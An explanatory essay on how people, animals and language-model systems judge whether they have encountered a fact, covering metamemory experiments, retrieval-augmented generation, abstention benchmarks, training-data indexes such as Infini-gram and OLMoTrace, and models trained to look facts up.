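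Familiar words in a question can also make people less willing to say "don't know". In the experiments in *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, 2013), students first rated how pleasant various words were. They then studied word pairs, half of which began with a word they had already rated. In the test, they saw the first word of a pair and had to pick its partner from three options or say they didn't know.

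In the first experiment, students answered "don't know" 24% of the time when they had rated the first word earlier and 30% when they had not. In the next two experiments, the differences were 4 and 6 percentage points. The students had learned nothing about a word's partner from rating the word, and earlier studies had found that such exposure doesn't help people recognize the right answer. Hanczakowski and colleagues call this effect an "illusion of knowledge".

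The effect is small, and it didn't make the students careless, since 81% to 86% of the answers they chose to give were right in each condition. They also gave some correct answers they would otherwise have held back, so their total number of correct answers rose slightly. Still, their willingness to answer depended partly on how familiar the question was, much as a language model may answer a question about Astrid Lindgren's dentist because Lindgren's name is familiar.

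### Monkeys that decline a memory test

Animals can't describe their memories, but they can choose whether to take a test. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes a 2001 experiment in which rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, were tested on picking it out from other pictures. On some trials, the monkeys could choose at the end of the delay whether to take the test. They got a favorite food if they took it and answered correctly, and always got something they liked less if they declined. On other trials, they had to take the test.

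The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often after longer delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten the picture. Hampton then included some trials with no picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember. The monkeys declined the overwhelming majority of those tests.

In an experiment before Hampton's, a dolphin had to judge whether a tone was at a certain pitch or below it, and could press a third paddle to get an easier tone. It used this paddle mostly for the hardest tones, but it may have learned which tones rarely brought a reward, or it may have reacted to its own hesitation. Hampton's monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw it, so hesitating over the options couldn't help them. They also saw new pictures every day, so they couldn't learn which ones to avoid.

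Hampton tentatively concludes that the monkeys were most likely judging their own memory. Seeing a picture may instead have put them in an attentive state, and they may have taken the test when they noticed that state. Other experiments support the main finding. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), a review, reports that rhesus monkeys in later studies also declined tests after long delays or when there had been nothing to remember. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) found that the monkeys decline difficult tests of which picture came first. Pigeons have not reliably shown this kind of behavior.

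Even if the monkeys were judging their memory, they may not have recalled the picture while deciding. Hampton suggests that they could have judged how vivid the memory was, or whether they could recall the occasion. They could also have detected a "memory flag", a sign that a memory was present but not of what it contained. This would be very close to judging only whether they had seen something before. But the test was about one recent picture, and a flag for that would be much simpler to keep than a flag for every fact met in a lifetime.

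### When the match, the store or the monitoring fails

In 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott published a well-known demonstration of false recognition. People hear a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Later, many of them say that the list included "sleep", which it didn't. They are often confident, and some say they specifically remember hearing the word.

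People remember the list well enough, but they mistake the new word "sleep" for one they heard, mainly because it fits almost everything on the list. Norman and O'Reilly's model suggests that the hippocampus can't always prevent this. When the studied items have too much in common, the hippocampal part of the model strongly recalls their shared features, even in response to a new item. Errors in monitoring may also contribute, since "sleep" can come to mind while people listen and they may later mistake the thought for something they heard.

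People with amnesia tend to make this mistake less often, but they also recognize fewer of the words they really heard. They seem to retain too little of the list for "sleep" to match it strongly, so their lower rate of false alarms is a side effect of poorer memory. Similarly, someone who has read closely about a dozen bridges from the 1930s might be more likely than a casual reader to falsely recognize a sentence about a thirteenth.

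In *source amnesia*, people remember a fact but not where they learned it. Researchers have taught patients with amnesia obscure or invented facts and questioned them later. Some patients gave the right answer but did not know that the researchers had told them, and attributed it to something like a newspaper or a lucky guess. Their memory seems to have kept the fact without its context. But the context may sometimes be stored and hard to retrieve, since people with frontal lobe damage can also confuse sources while remembering the facts fairly well.

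Damage to parts of the frontal lobes can also cause *confabulation*, in which people describe events that never happened and believe what they are saying. A patient who has been in the hospital for weeks may describe a morning spent at the office. The story often draws on real memories from another time. Healthy people also have ideas and old memories that don't fit the present, but they usually reject them before speaking. In confabulation, this monitoring fails, though rarely by itself, since many of these patients also have poor memories.

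Better storage would barely help a system with this last problem. Nguyen and colleagues found a loosely similar problem in language models, where the parts that promote abstaining were often too weak to stop a bad answer.

### Knowing a fact without remembering learning it

When Sloan decided against guessing the name of a Ruby method, it felt like checking memory and finding no record. Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, uses the term *trace-access* for the common view that people have a special monitor that can detect whether an answer is in memory before they try to retrieve it. Such a monitor would explain why people sometimes feel sure they know a name they can't recall.

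Koriat argues instead for an *accessibility* account, in which people cannot directly inspect what they have stored. They try to remember, and judge whether they know the answer from whatever comes to mind. If nothing does, they feel that they don't know it, but a first letter, a related name or several associations make them feel that they do, even if some of these clues are wrong.

Fast "don't know" answers and the monkeys' choices fit either account, because retrieving nothing is itself evidence of not knowing. The illusion of knowledge is harder to explain with a monitor that detects the answer, because making part of the question familiar changed people's responses without telling them anything more about the answer.

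People can sometimes judge whether they know something without searching memory for it. Hampton compares asking a psychologist whether they remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book with asking whether they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. The psychologist would have to search memory for the title, but could be confident about answering the child before hearing the question. A friend who knew about the psychologist's training could make that second judgment just as well. Kadavath and colleagues' models may have judged their knowledge in a similar way much of the time, since their confidence depended more on the question than on what the particular model had learned.

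People have little memory of learning most of their general knowledge. Many people know that Paris is the capital of France, and hardly any of them remember learning it, but they don't conclude that they never did. Tulving later made this difference part of the recognition test by asking people whether they "remember" meeting an item or just "know" that they did. Knowledge of a fact and memory of the occasion for learning it can each exist without the other. Jon, the patient with developmental amnesia, knows many facts without remembering the occasions on which he learned them, while another person might clearly remember a guide explaining the history of the Marl Bridge but not the year it opened.

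"I know this" and "I remember learning this" are therefore separate judgments, and people can usually make only the first about general knowledge. Sloan may well have been right that the method names were unfamiliar, but having no memory of learning them would have been weak evidence of that, because Sloan had no memory of learning most of the familiar methods either. An AI system that could look up where it first encountered each fact could do something people mostly can't.

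## Can a searchable store of text tell a model what it has seen?

Many chatbots already use software that searches large collections of text. With the right index, a program can determine almost with certainty whether a collection contains a particular string of words. Determining whether it contains a particular fact is much harder, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. And a language model that receives the search results may answer a question even when the answer isn't in them.

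### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The usual way to connect a model to an external store is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined the knowledge in a model's weights with a searchable collection of text, partly because models on their own couldn't give the provenance of their answers. A typical system works like this:

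1. A program splits the documents into short passages.
2. A small network called an *encoder* turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When someone asks a question, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the system looks for the passages with the closest embeddings. This is *nearest-neighbour search*.
4. The system inserts the best few passages into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

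If someone asks when the Marl Bridge opened, the search should find the passage from the local history, and the model can then read off 1934 and cite the book. This is close to the two-store proposal, except that the model has also learned a great many facts in its weights. It can answer from either source, and the answer alone doesn't reveal which one it used. (Some researchers train models to look facts up instead of learning them.)

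### Models that search at every word

An earlier design, the *nearest neighbour language model* or kNN-LM, searches its store before predicting each word. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a collection of text to build the kind of table that Yogatama and colleagues later called episodic. It pairs each word with 1,024 numbers that summarize the context before it. To predict a new word, kNN-LM finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one. The store's probability for a word *y* is then

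*S*(*y*) = (sum of e^(−*d*) over neighbours followed by *y*) / (sum of e^(−*d*) over all neighbours)

where *d* is the distance between a stored context and the current one. The final prediction mixes this with the ordinary model's probability, *M*(*y*):

*p*(*y*) = *λS*(*y*) + (1 − *λ*)*M*(*y*)

The researchers set *λ* once for a whole collection, and 0.25 worked best when the store held the model's own training text. The store improved predictions noticeably, especially for rare patterns such as names and facts. A model trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia, with a store of 3 billion words, predicted text better than a model trained on all 3 billion.

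However, the formula for *S*(*y*) discards the absolute distances, which are needed to judge whether the model has seen something before. Two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 get 73% and 27% of the probability, and they would get the same shares at distances 101 and 102, even though nothing in the store would then resemble the current context.

Yogatama and colleagues replaced the fixed *λ* with a gate that changes from word to word. Their model, SPALM, computes

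*g* = *σ*(**w** · **h**)

**z** = (1 − *g*)**m** + *g***h**

and predicts the next word from **z**. Here **h** summarizes the current context, **m** summarizes the words retrieved from the store, **w** is a list of learned weights, and *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When *g* is close to 1, the model ignores the store. But *g* depends only on **h**, so the gate can learn which contexts usually benefit from a search, and can't detect whether this particular search found anything close. The researchers also tried using the distances when computing **m**, which didn't improve predictions.

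Better predictions don't show that a model remembers particular items. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of kNN-LM's improvement without retrieval by combining two of the model's internal summaries.

### Five steps to a correct "seen"

For a RAG system to recognize a fact that it has stored, five things have to go right:

1. The system wrote the fact to the store in usable form.
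2. The question's embedding is close to the embedding of the right passage.
3. The search finds that passage.
4. The passage's score is high enough for the system to accept it.
5. The model goes by the result.

Suppose each of the first four steps succeeds 95% of the time, provided the earlier ones have. The hit rate is then 0.95⁴, or about 81%, if the model always follows the result. If it follows the result only 95% of the time, the rate drops to 77%. For the first four steps together to reach 95%, each would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

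Every step can fail. A program that splits the local history into passages may end one with "the Marl Bridge" and begin the next with "It opened in 1934", so that neither contains the whole fact. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the length of the embedding limits how many different sets of documents can come up as the top results. Even leading encoders failed a test built around this limit, though its questions were very simple. The search usually takes shortcuts too. For speed, kNN-LM sorts the entries in its store into 4,096 clusters and looks in only the 32 that seem closest, so it misses an entry in any of the others.

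*Beyond Top-K* (2026) gives a small illustration with 51 questions, two of which depended on evidence that PDF conversion had damaged. When the system searched by embeddings, 13 failures occurred because the evidence never reached the model, 11 because the model abstained on answerable questions, and 14 because it gave unsupported answers.

### Why no score means "absent"

Nearest-neighbour search always returns something. If the store contains nothing about the Marl Bridge, the search returns passages about other bridges, and the system has to decide whether the nearest passage is near enough. Most systems measure nearness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

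The meaning of a cosine similarity of 0.8 depends on the encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences, 24.5% of which people had rated as very similar. With one encoder, 17.5% of the pairs passed a threshold of 0.8, and with another, 84.5% did, although both ranked the pairs about equally well. A search only needs the right passage to score higher than the wrong ones, whatever the scores are.

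Engineers can correct for this. Tacheny used other sentence pairs to fit a curve for each encoder that converts its scores to the human scale. With a threshold of 0.8 on the new scale, 79–86% of the accepted pairs were very similar by human ratings, whichever encoder or type of curve he used. At least one in seven was therefore wrongly accepted, and the converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets that people had rated under other instructions. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) recommends setting a separate threshold for each combination of encoder and subject area. Even that may not be enough, since *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023) notes that a single encoder's scores vary from question to question.

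Even a perfect measure of similarity would have trouble telling 1943 from 1934, just as a filter that tolerates small changes does. Adding text to the store makes this worse, because a store that describes thousands of bridges is more likely to contain a close match for a bridge it doesn't describe.

### When the search finds nothing

A system with a threshold for accepting passages can return nothing, but this is weak evidence that the store lacks the fact if the search often misses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions concern facts in the store, and the system finds 81% of those facts but wrongly accepts a passage for 5% of the other 100 questions. It then reports "not found" for 171 facts that are in the store and 95 that aren't, so "not found" is right only 36% of the time.

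A failed search is more informative when the search is more explicit. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) compared two systems after removing the passages that answered a set of questions. One used a mix of ordinary search methods, which can return related passages that don't help. In the other, the model wrote logical searches for required words, such as "Marl" and "opened" together. With the logical searches, refusals rose from 76.7% to 82.8% and unsupported wrong answers fell from 12.8% to 8.3%. The researchers think repeated failures to find the required words gave the model a clearer sign that the evidence was missing. But a search that requires "opened" could still miss a book that says the bridge "was finished in 1934".

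Even researchers find it hard to tell when retrieved text lacks an answer. Test designers often label a few documents as containing the answer to a question, and count a search as a failure if it returns none of them. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, checked these failures for four search systems. The retrieved text actually contained the answer in 28% of the weakest system's failures and 72% of the strongest system's. A test that relies on such labels would count many good answers as hallucinations.

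### Answering when the text doesn't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of the last step, in which the model has to base its response on the search result. It calls retrieved text *sufficient* if the text supports some plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example in which the question is which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage about why web pages return 404 errors is relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention the laboratory.

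People used this definition to label 115 difficult examples and found the retrieved text insufficient in 52. The table shows how five models answered those 52, with their wrong answers on the other 63 for comparison.

| Model | Right, text insufficient | Abstained, text insufficient | Wrong, text insufficient | Wrong, text sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% | 14% |
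| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemma 27B | 10% | 56% | 35% | 25% |

With so few examples, small differences between models mean little, but every model gave wrong answers where it should have abstained.

To test more questions, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the text was sufficient, which it did correctly for 93% of the labelled examples. On about 1,450 questions from three standard collections, models abstained less often with retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstentions fell from 100% to 18.6% in one comparison, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this was appropriate, since the retrieved text often contained the answer. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying change in Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any text and 66.1% wrongly with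 insufficient text. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient text, which may have been harder, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Some models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these questions were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and for others the model already knew the answer or could supply the missing part from its weights. This is a good reason not to make a general-purpose assistant abstain whenever the text is insufficient. But when a system is judging whether it has seen something before, a correct answer from its weights is still a false alarm if the system reports it as found in the store.

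Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own confidence to decide when the model should abstain. This raised by 2–10% the share of correct answers among those the model gave. Training a model to abstain was less successful. They trained the small model Mistral on 2,000 examples, including 400 with insufficient text for which the correct response was "I don't know". On one collection, abstentions then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

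### Newer models and near misses

More recent models do well at detecting that an answer is missing when the text is plainly irrelevant. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) tested three small models by giving them five irrelevant documents with each question. Two of them detected that the answer was missing more than 99% of the time, and the third did so 94% of the time.

It is harder for a model to abstain when the text is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 questions, each with a passage that might or might not contain the answer. When it didn't, leading commercial models still answered 8.5–11.3% of the time, and openly available models without special training did so 29–51% of the time. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found the opposite mistake in some models, which abstain even though the text contains the answer.

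Getting a model to abstain is even harder when the text is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions, each with several sets of five passages. In one set, all five were on a similar topic but lacked the answer. In another, one of the five had been altered. Telling the models to abstain if the evidence was inadequate worked well when the answer was missing, but not when the text was misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that the text answers only in part.

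*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) traces unsupported answers to training that rewards answers and never penalizes answering without support. The researchers trained models on several versions of each question, with supporting passages, conflicting passages, or none that helped. The models learned to abstain when the search hadn't found support, and they answered supported questions about as accurately as models trained only to answer. Pairing the same question with different evidence may be why this worked better than the "I don't know" examples did for Mistral. The method doesn't yet teach a model to judge evidence that is only partly relevant.

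Models that run their own searches can also fail by not reading what they find. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models given the same search results answered without opening a single page in 2.6% to 76% of cases. Answers based only on the short search extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% or less when the model had opened a page. Some developers now have the system check its evidence before it answers. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that keeps searching until it has found enough text to answer the question.

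Without a store, a model may say that something doesn't exist when it only lacks a record of it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that models without retrieval denied the question's premise in 32.4% of their replies to unanswerable questions, for example by saying that the thing in question didn't exist. A single search cut this to 13.8%. If the Marl Bridge exists but a model has never read about it, the model can truthfully say "I have no record of a Marl Bridge" but not "there is no Marl Bridge".

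### When the text and the weights disagree

Suppose the weights favour 1943, from the misprinted leaflet, but the search returns the local history, which gives 1934. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this contradiction between the weights and a retrieved passage as one of three kinds of *knowledge conflict*. The other two are contradictions between retrieved passages and contradictions within the weights.

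Experiments have produced different results on whether models follow a passage or their own memory when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several. In a 2021 experiment, researchers replaced a name in a passage, and models kept to their remembered answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, researchers wrote fluent passages supporting a false answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Following the text can also be a mistake. When a task called for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time, but a highly plausible conflicting passage cut this to 33.7%.

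*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text has the least influence on a model's answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Yet these are the facts for which an up-to-date store is most useful.

Engineers would like a setting inside the model that makes it rely on the retrieved text over its weights. Earlier research found attention heads that seemed to favour one or the other, but *Memory vs. Context?* describes later experiments in which such heads switched roles when the conflict between text and weights changed slightly. It may be safer for the program around the model to show the search result next to the model's answer. If the text gives 1934 and the model answers 1943, a user can then see both dates and the source of the first.

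### Searching the training data itself

A RAG system searches documents that someone has chosen, and these may have little to do with the text that trained the model. The most direct way to answer "was this in my training data?" is to index the training data. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, did this for several public collections, with 5 trillion *tokens* in total. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read.)

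Their index is a *suffix array*. Each position in the text starts a string that runs to the end of the text, and the suffix array lists the positions in the alphabetical order of these strings. Every place where the text reads "The Marl Bridge opened" therefore falls in one unbroken stretch of the list, just as words with the same first letters are together in a dictionary. A program can find the start of that stretch by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 41 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. It finds the end in the same way, and the length of the stretch is the number of times the phrase occurs.

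The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the list. An index of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 10 terabytes of disk, and one large computer built it in two days. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index to 44% of the size of the original text and indexed 46 terabytes. Its searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for very short strings and up to 25 seconds for strings of 1,000 characters. A Bloom filter would be far smaller than either index, but both indexes can search for a phrase of any length and retrieve the documents that contain it.

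*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such an index to check the output of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. After a model writes a response, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches that also occur word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. It keeps the ones with the longest and rarest wording, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and a user could open training documents containing the same words and follow a link to the original web page.

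Searching an index of the training text for exact matches avoids most of the five steps' problems. The index covers the whole training set, the search doesn't skip anything, exact matching needs no similarity threshold, and the model doesn't affect the result. For a public model like OLMo, this is the closest thing yet to a reliable way to check what was in the training data. Companies that keep their training data private could run the same search, but outsiders can't.

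Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the model's output and may not support it. For example, a matching sentence about the Marl Bridge might come from a list of common mistakes in local guidebooks.

### What exact matching misses

The remaining difficulty is choosing what to search for. Searching for "opened in 1934" will return documents about many other things, while searching for a full sentence about the bridge will miss documents that word the fact differently, as it does with a Bloom filter.

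No particular length solves this. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, looked for 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them. For some, the data still contained near-copies or shorter overlapping pieces, and others followed a simple pattern such as counting. An exact search would have found none of these sequences in the new model's training data. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share that could still be completed fell to about 1%.

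Small, regular changes to a text can hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and for stretches longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that can find a phrase even when some of its words have been changed. The search starts with the first word of the phrase, lists words with similar embeddings, and discards any that don't occur in the text. It then extends the remaining candidates by another word and repeats the process, which keeps the number of possibilities manageable. It also allows for some added or missing words. Nearly all searches of 1.4 trillion tokens take less than 0.3 seconds.

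They used it to look for test questions that had leaked into training data. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the new method flagged 36 more. Of these, 18 were the same question with small changes such as an added comma, 11 were the same problem with different numbers, and 7 were false matches. The first two groups both count as leaks to someone checking whether a test is fair. But if the goal is to judge whether a model has seen a particular fact, a match with different numbers is a mistake, like accepting 1943 for 1934, so only 18 of the 36 extra matches would be correct. The method also brings back the need for a threshold, and it can't match "U.S." with "United States" because it compares one word at a time.

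Yoneda and colleagues suggest comparing combinations of words as a next step. Another approach is to have a language model check the matches, as Gu and colleagues did for nanochat. The model can recognize that "was finished in 1934" may answer the question and that "opened in 1943" contradicts the local history, but the result then depends on the model's judgment. The best method on Joren and colleagues' similar task, judging whether a text is sufficient, reached 93% accuracy, slightly below the 95% assumed for each of the five steps.

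## What happens when a model is trained to keep facts out of its weights?

Small models that learn to look facts up answer many more factual questions correctly than ordinary models of the same size, and each fact they look up comes from an entry that a person can read. These models are the closest existing systems to the two-store proposal, but researchers have mostly tested whether the answers are right, not whether the system detects that a fact is missing. When the best of these models finds no matching entry, it answers from its weights.

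### How a model learns to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues, who gave the example of dividing a sentence about Napoleon into common knowledge and particular facts, used the same division to train what they call a *limited memory language model*, or LMLM. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), the later version of their work, gives the details.

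GPT-4o first marked the facts in a small set of passages. The researchers used these to train a smaller model, which marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact has a name, a relation and a value, such as "Marl Bridge; year of opening; 1934". This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. The researchers also inserted each fact into the training text as a lookup, just before the words that state it:

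The Marl Bridge opened in (look up Marl Bridge, year of opening → 1934) 1934.

Training pushes up almost the same quantity as in an ordinary model:

*L* = Σ *m*ₜ₊₁ log *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ; **W**)

The new factor *m* is 0 for values that come from the database and 1 for nearly everything else. The model therefore gets no reward for predicting the "1934" inside the lookup. The second "1934" does count, but the model can copy it from a few words earlier, so there is little pressure to store it in the weights. The model still has to learn when to write a query and what to put in it.

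When someone uses the model, it writes normally until it produces a query. A program then uses the cosine similarity of embeddings to find the most similar name and relation in the database, and inserts the value. If the best similarity is below 0.6, the program inserts "unknown" instead.

Zhao and colleagues had their models write short biographies and measured their FactScore, the share of claims that a trusted source supported. An ordinary model with 382 million weights scored 14.0%, and an LMLM of the same size scored 31.9%. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%. Training with lookups took about 1.7 times as much computation, and the model took about 2.2 times as long to produce each token.

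The researchers also tried moving only some of the facts out of the weights, starting with those for which a lookup helped most. In a smaller model, FactScore rose from 10.1% with no facts moved to 26.1% with half of them moved and 30.6% with all of them moved. Moving half the facts therefore gave most of the gain in accuracy. But judging whether the model has seen something before requires a nearly complete store.

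### Searching with the model's internal state

An LMLM has to fit every fact into a name, a relation and a value, and then write a query that matches. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Its model produces a special token when it needs a fact, and the model's internal state at that token, a list of numbers, serves as the query. The store pairs lists of the same kind with short pieces of text. The program inserts the text whose list is closest to the query, and the model continues from there.

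To build the store, Feldman and colleagues ran the trained model over the annotated documents and saved its internal state just before each fact. The entry for the Marl Bridge would pair the state after "The Marl Bridge opened in" with the text "1934", and would record which document it came from. This gives the fact real provenance, but the program inserts only the closest match, so the user wouldn't find out if another entry gave 1943.

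The model learns to search by matching each fact with a question that it answers, such as "When did the Marl Bridge open?" If **f** is the model's state before the fact and **q** is its state after the question, training reduces

−log [ e^(**f** · **q**/*τ*) / Σ e^(**f** · **q**ₖ/*τ*) ]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch and *τ* is a constant. This pushes the right question's score above the others. A similar term does the same in the other direction, from questions to facts. Every fact in training has a matching question, so the model never practises on a query for which the correct result is "nothing matches".

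The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per weight, a model with 360 million weights could devote only 3 bits to each entry, even if it stored nothing else. With 3 bits per entry, the best possible membership tester that never misses an entry would accept one in eight unseen claims.

The table shows the results for models of this size trained on web text. SimpleQA consists of difficult questions with short answers, and PopQA of questions about obscure people, places and works. In T-REx, the model fills in a fact missing from a sentence.

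| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with the store disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| PopQA | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| TriviaQA | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| T-REx | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |

Much of this gain comes from having something to search, which doesn't require keeping facts out of the weights. When Feldman and colleagues gave the ordinary model retrieved Wikipedia passages, it scored 15.3% on SimpleQA and beat Co-LMLM without passages on TriviaQA and T-REx, though not on PopQA. The stronger reason to move facts out of the weights is that the system then has fewer unrecorded facts to draw on.

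### Leaked facts or lucky guesses?

With the store disabled, Co-LMLM still gets 17.3% on PopQA and 33.3% on T-REx. Some of these correct answers may come from facts that leaked into the weights, and others may be guesses.

With its store disabled, Co-LMLM scores only slightly below the ordinary model on PopQA, but most of its correct answers are probably guesses rather than facts that leaked into its weights. Zhao and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-2 on the same questions, reworded as sentences to complete, and got 18.5%, 19.1% and 18.5%, although the largest model has six times as many weights as the smallest. The larger models should have done better if these scores reflected memory for obscure facts, so a score in the high teens looks more like the result of guessing.

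The answers in T-REx are also easy to guess. Zhao and colleagues give the example "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", which should be completed with "actor". A model gets credit if the answer is among its first five words. SimpleQA answers are much harder to guess. The disabled model got only about 5 of 1,000 questions right, but the ordinary model got only about 13, so this test could hardly have detected a leak.

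Leakage seems most likely on TriviaQA, since its questions are about better-known subjects and the disabled model kept half of the ordinary model's score. Feldman and colleagues left some of this knowledge in the weights on purpose. Their instructions for marking facts exclude common knowledge, such as "Paris is the capital of France". A system that relied only on this store might therefore report that it had never seen one of the most frequently repeated facts in its training text.

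Other facts end up in the weights by accident. Feldman and colleagues checked parts of 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the annotations missed 19 of 723 facts. At that rate, about 6 million facts would remain unmarked across Wikipedia, and the model would learn from them as usual. Some training questions also revealed facts. One asked what position Arun Kumar Sharma held "before becoming a reader", but the article hadn't mentioned that later job yet.

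Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence that hiding the values works. They trained models on facts about invented authors, which no model could have known beforehand. Models trained the ordinary way soon learned to predict the values, while models trained with the values hidden remained bad at it.

The scores with the store disabled don't establish how much factual knowledge has leaked into the weights, partly because the model never learned to answer without lookups. Like Jang and colleagues' models, it may hold facts that it can't produce. Oddly, the model with its store disabled also scored higher on biographies than the ordinary model did. It may have made vaguer claims that were easier to support, but Feldman and colleagues don't explain the difference.

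### Separate neurons for each source

Researchers can distinguish leaks from guesses by training a second model without the document that contains the fact. If that model still gets the answer right, it must have guessed or worked it out from something else. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made this comparison in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* for a different kind of separation, in which the facts stay in the weights but each source has its own set of neurons.

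Their design builds on *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which first tried a simpler method that failed. Repeated texts could change only one group of neurons, the memory neurons, and all other texts could change only the rest. The model learned more slowly because the other neurons couldn't learn anything general from the repeated texts. Removing the memory neurons also harmed the model, because the rest of the network had come to depend on them.

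In the design that worked better, all texts train a shared group of neurons, so details that appear in only one text tend to get overwritten there. Each text also switches on its own selection from a second group, the *sinks*, which are active less often and so keep those details better. Once the sinks have learned a detail, the model already predicts it well, so training does little to store it in the shared neurons too.

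The separation was incomplete. An ordinary model that had seen 100 children's stories 128 times each predicted them almost perfectly. After the researchers removed the sinks from their model, its prediction error on those stories was still only about two-thirds that of a model that hadn't memorized them. In larger models, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new stories. The method also needs consistent labels, so that the same text always switches on the same sinks. It still worked with errors in 10% of the labels, but much less well with errors in 50%.

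The 2026 version applied this to about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer of the network has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determines which 100 sinks the article uses. Two articles share only one or two sinks on average, much as sparse codes in the hippocampus keep memories separate, but about 75,000 articles use each sink.

Ghosal and colleagues measured recall by comparing the probability of the right answer with the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. They tested each fact with its own article's sinks switched on, then with the sinks of the most similar other article. They also trained a second model without the target articles. This model could not recall some facts that appeared in only one article, and the original model largely lost those facts when the researchers switched off the article's sinks. Both models could recall other single-article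 facts under these conditions, so they must have inferred them from other articles. When articles shared more of their sinks, slightly more of the knowledge unique to each article leaked into the shared neurons.

The same comparison would help with Co-LMLM. Researchers could leave some documents out of training and see how many answers the model still gets right with the store disabled.

Separate sinks might also reveal whether a fact came from a particular article. If switching on the sinks for an article about the Marl Bridge makes the model much more likely to output "1934", the article probably contained that year. Ghosal and colleagues suggest using their method to trace a model's outputs to sources, but they have not yet shown that this works reliably.

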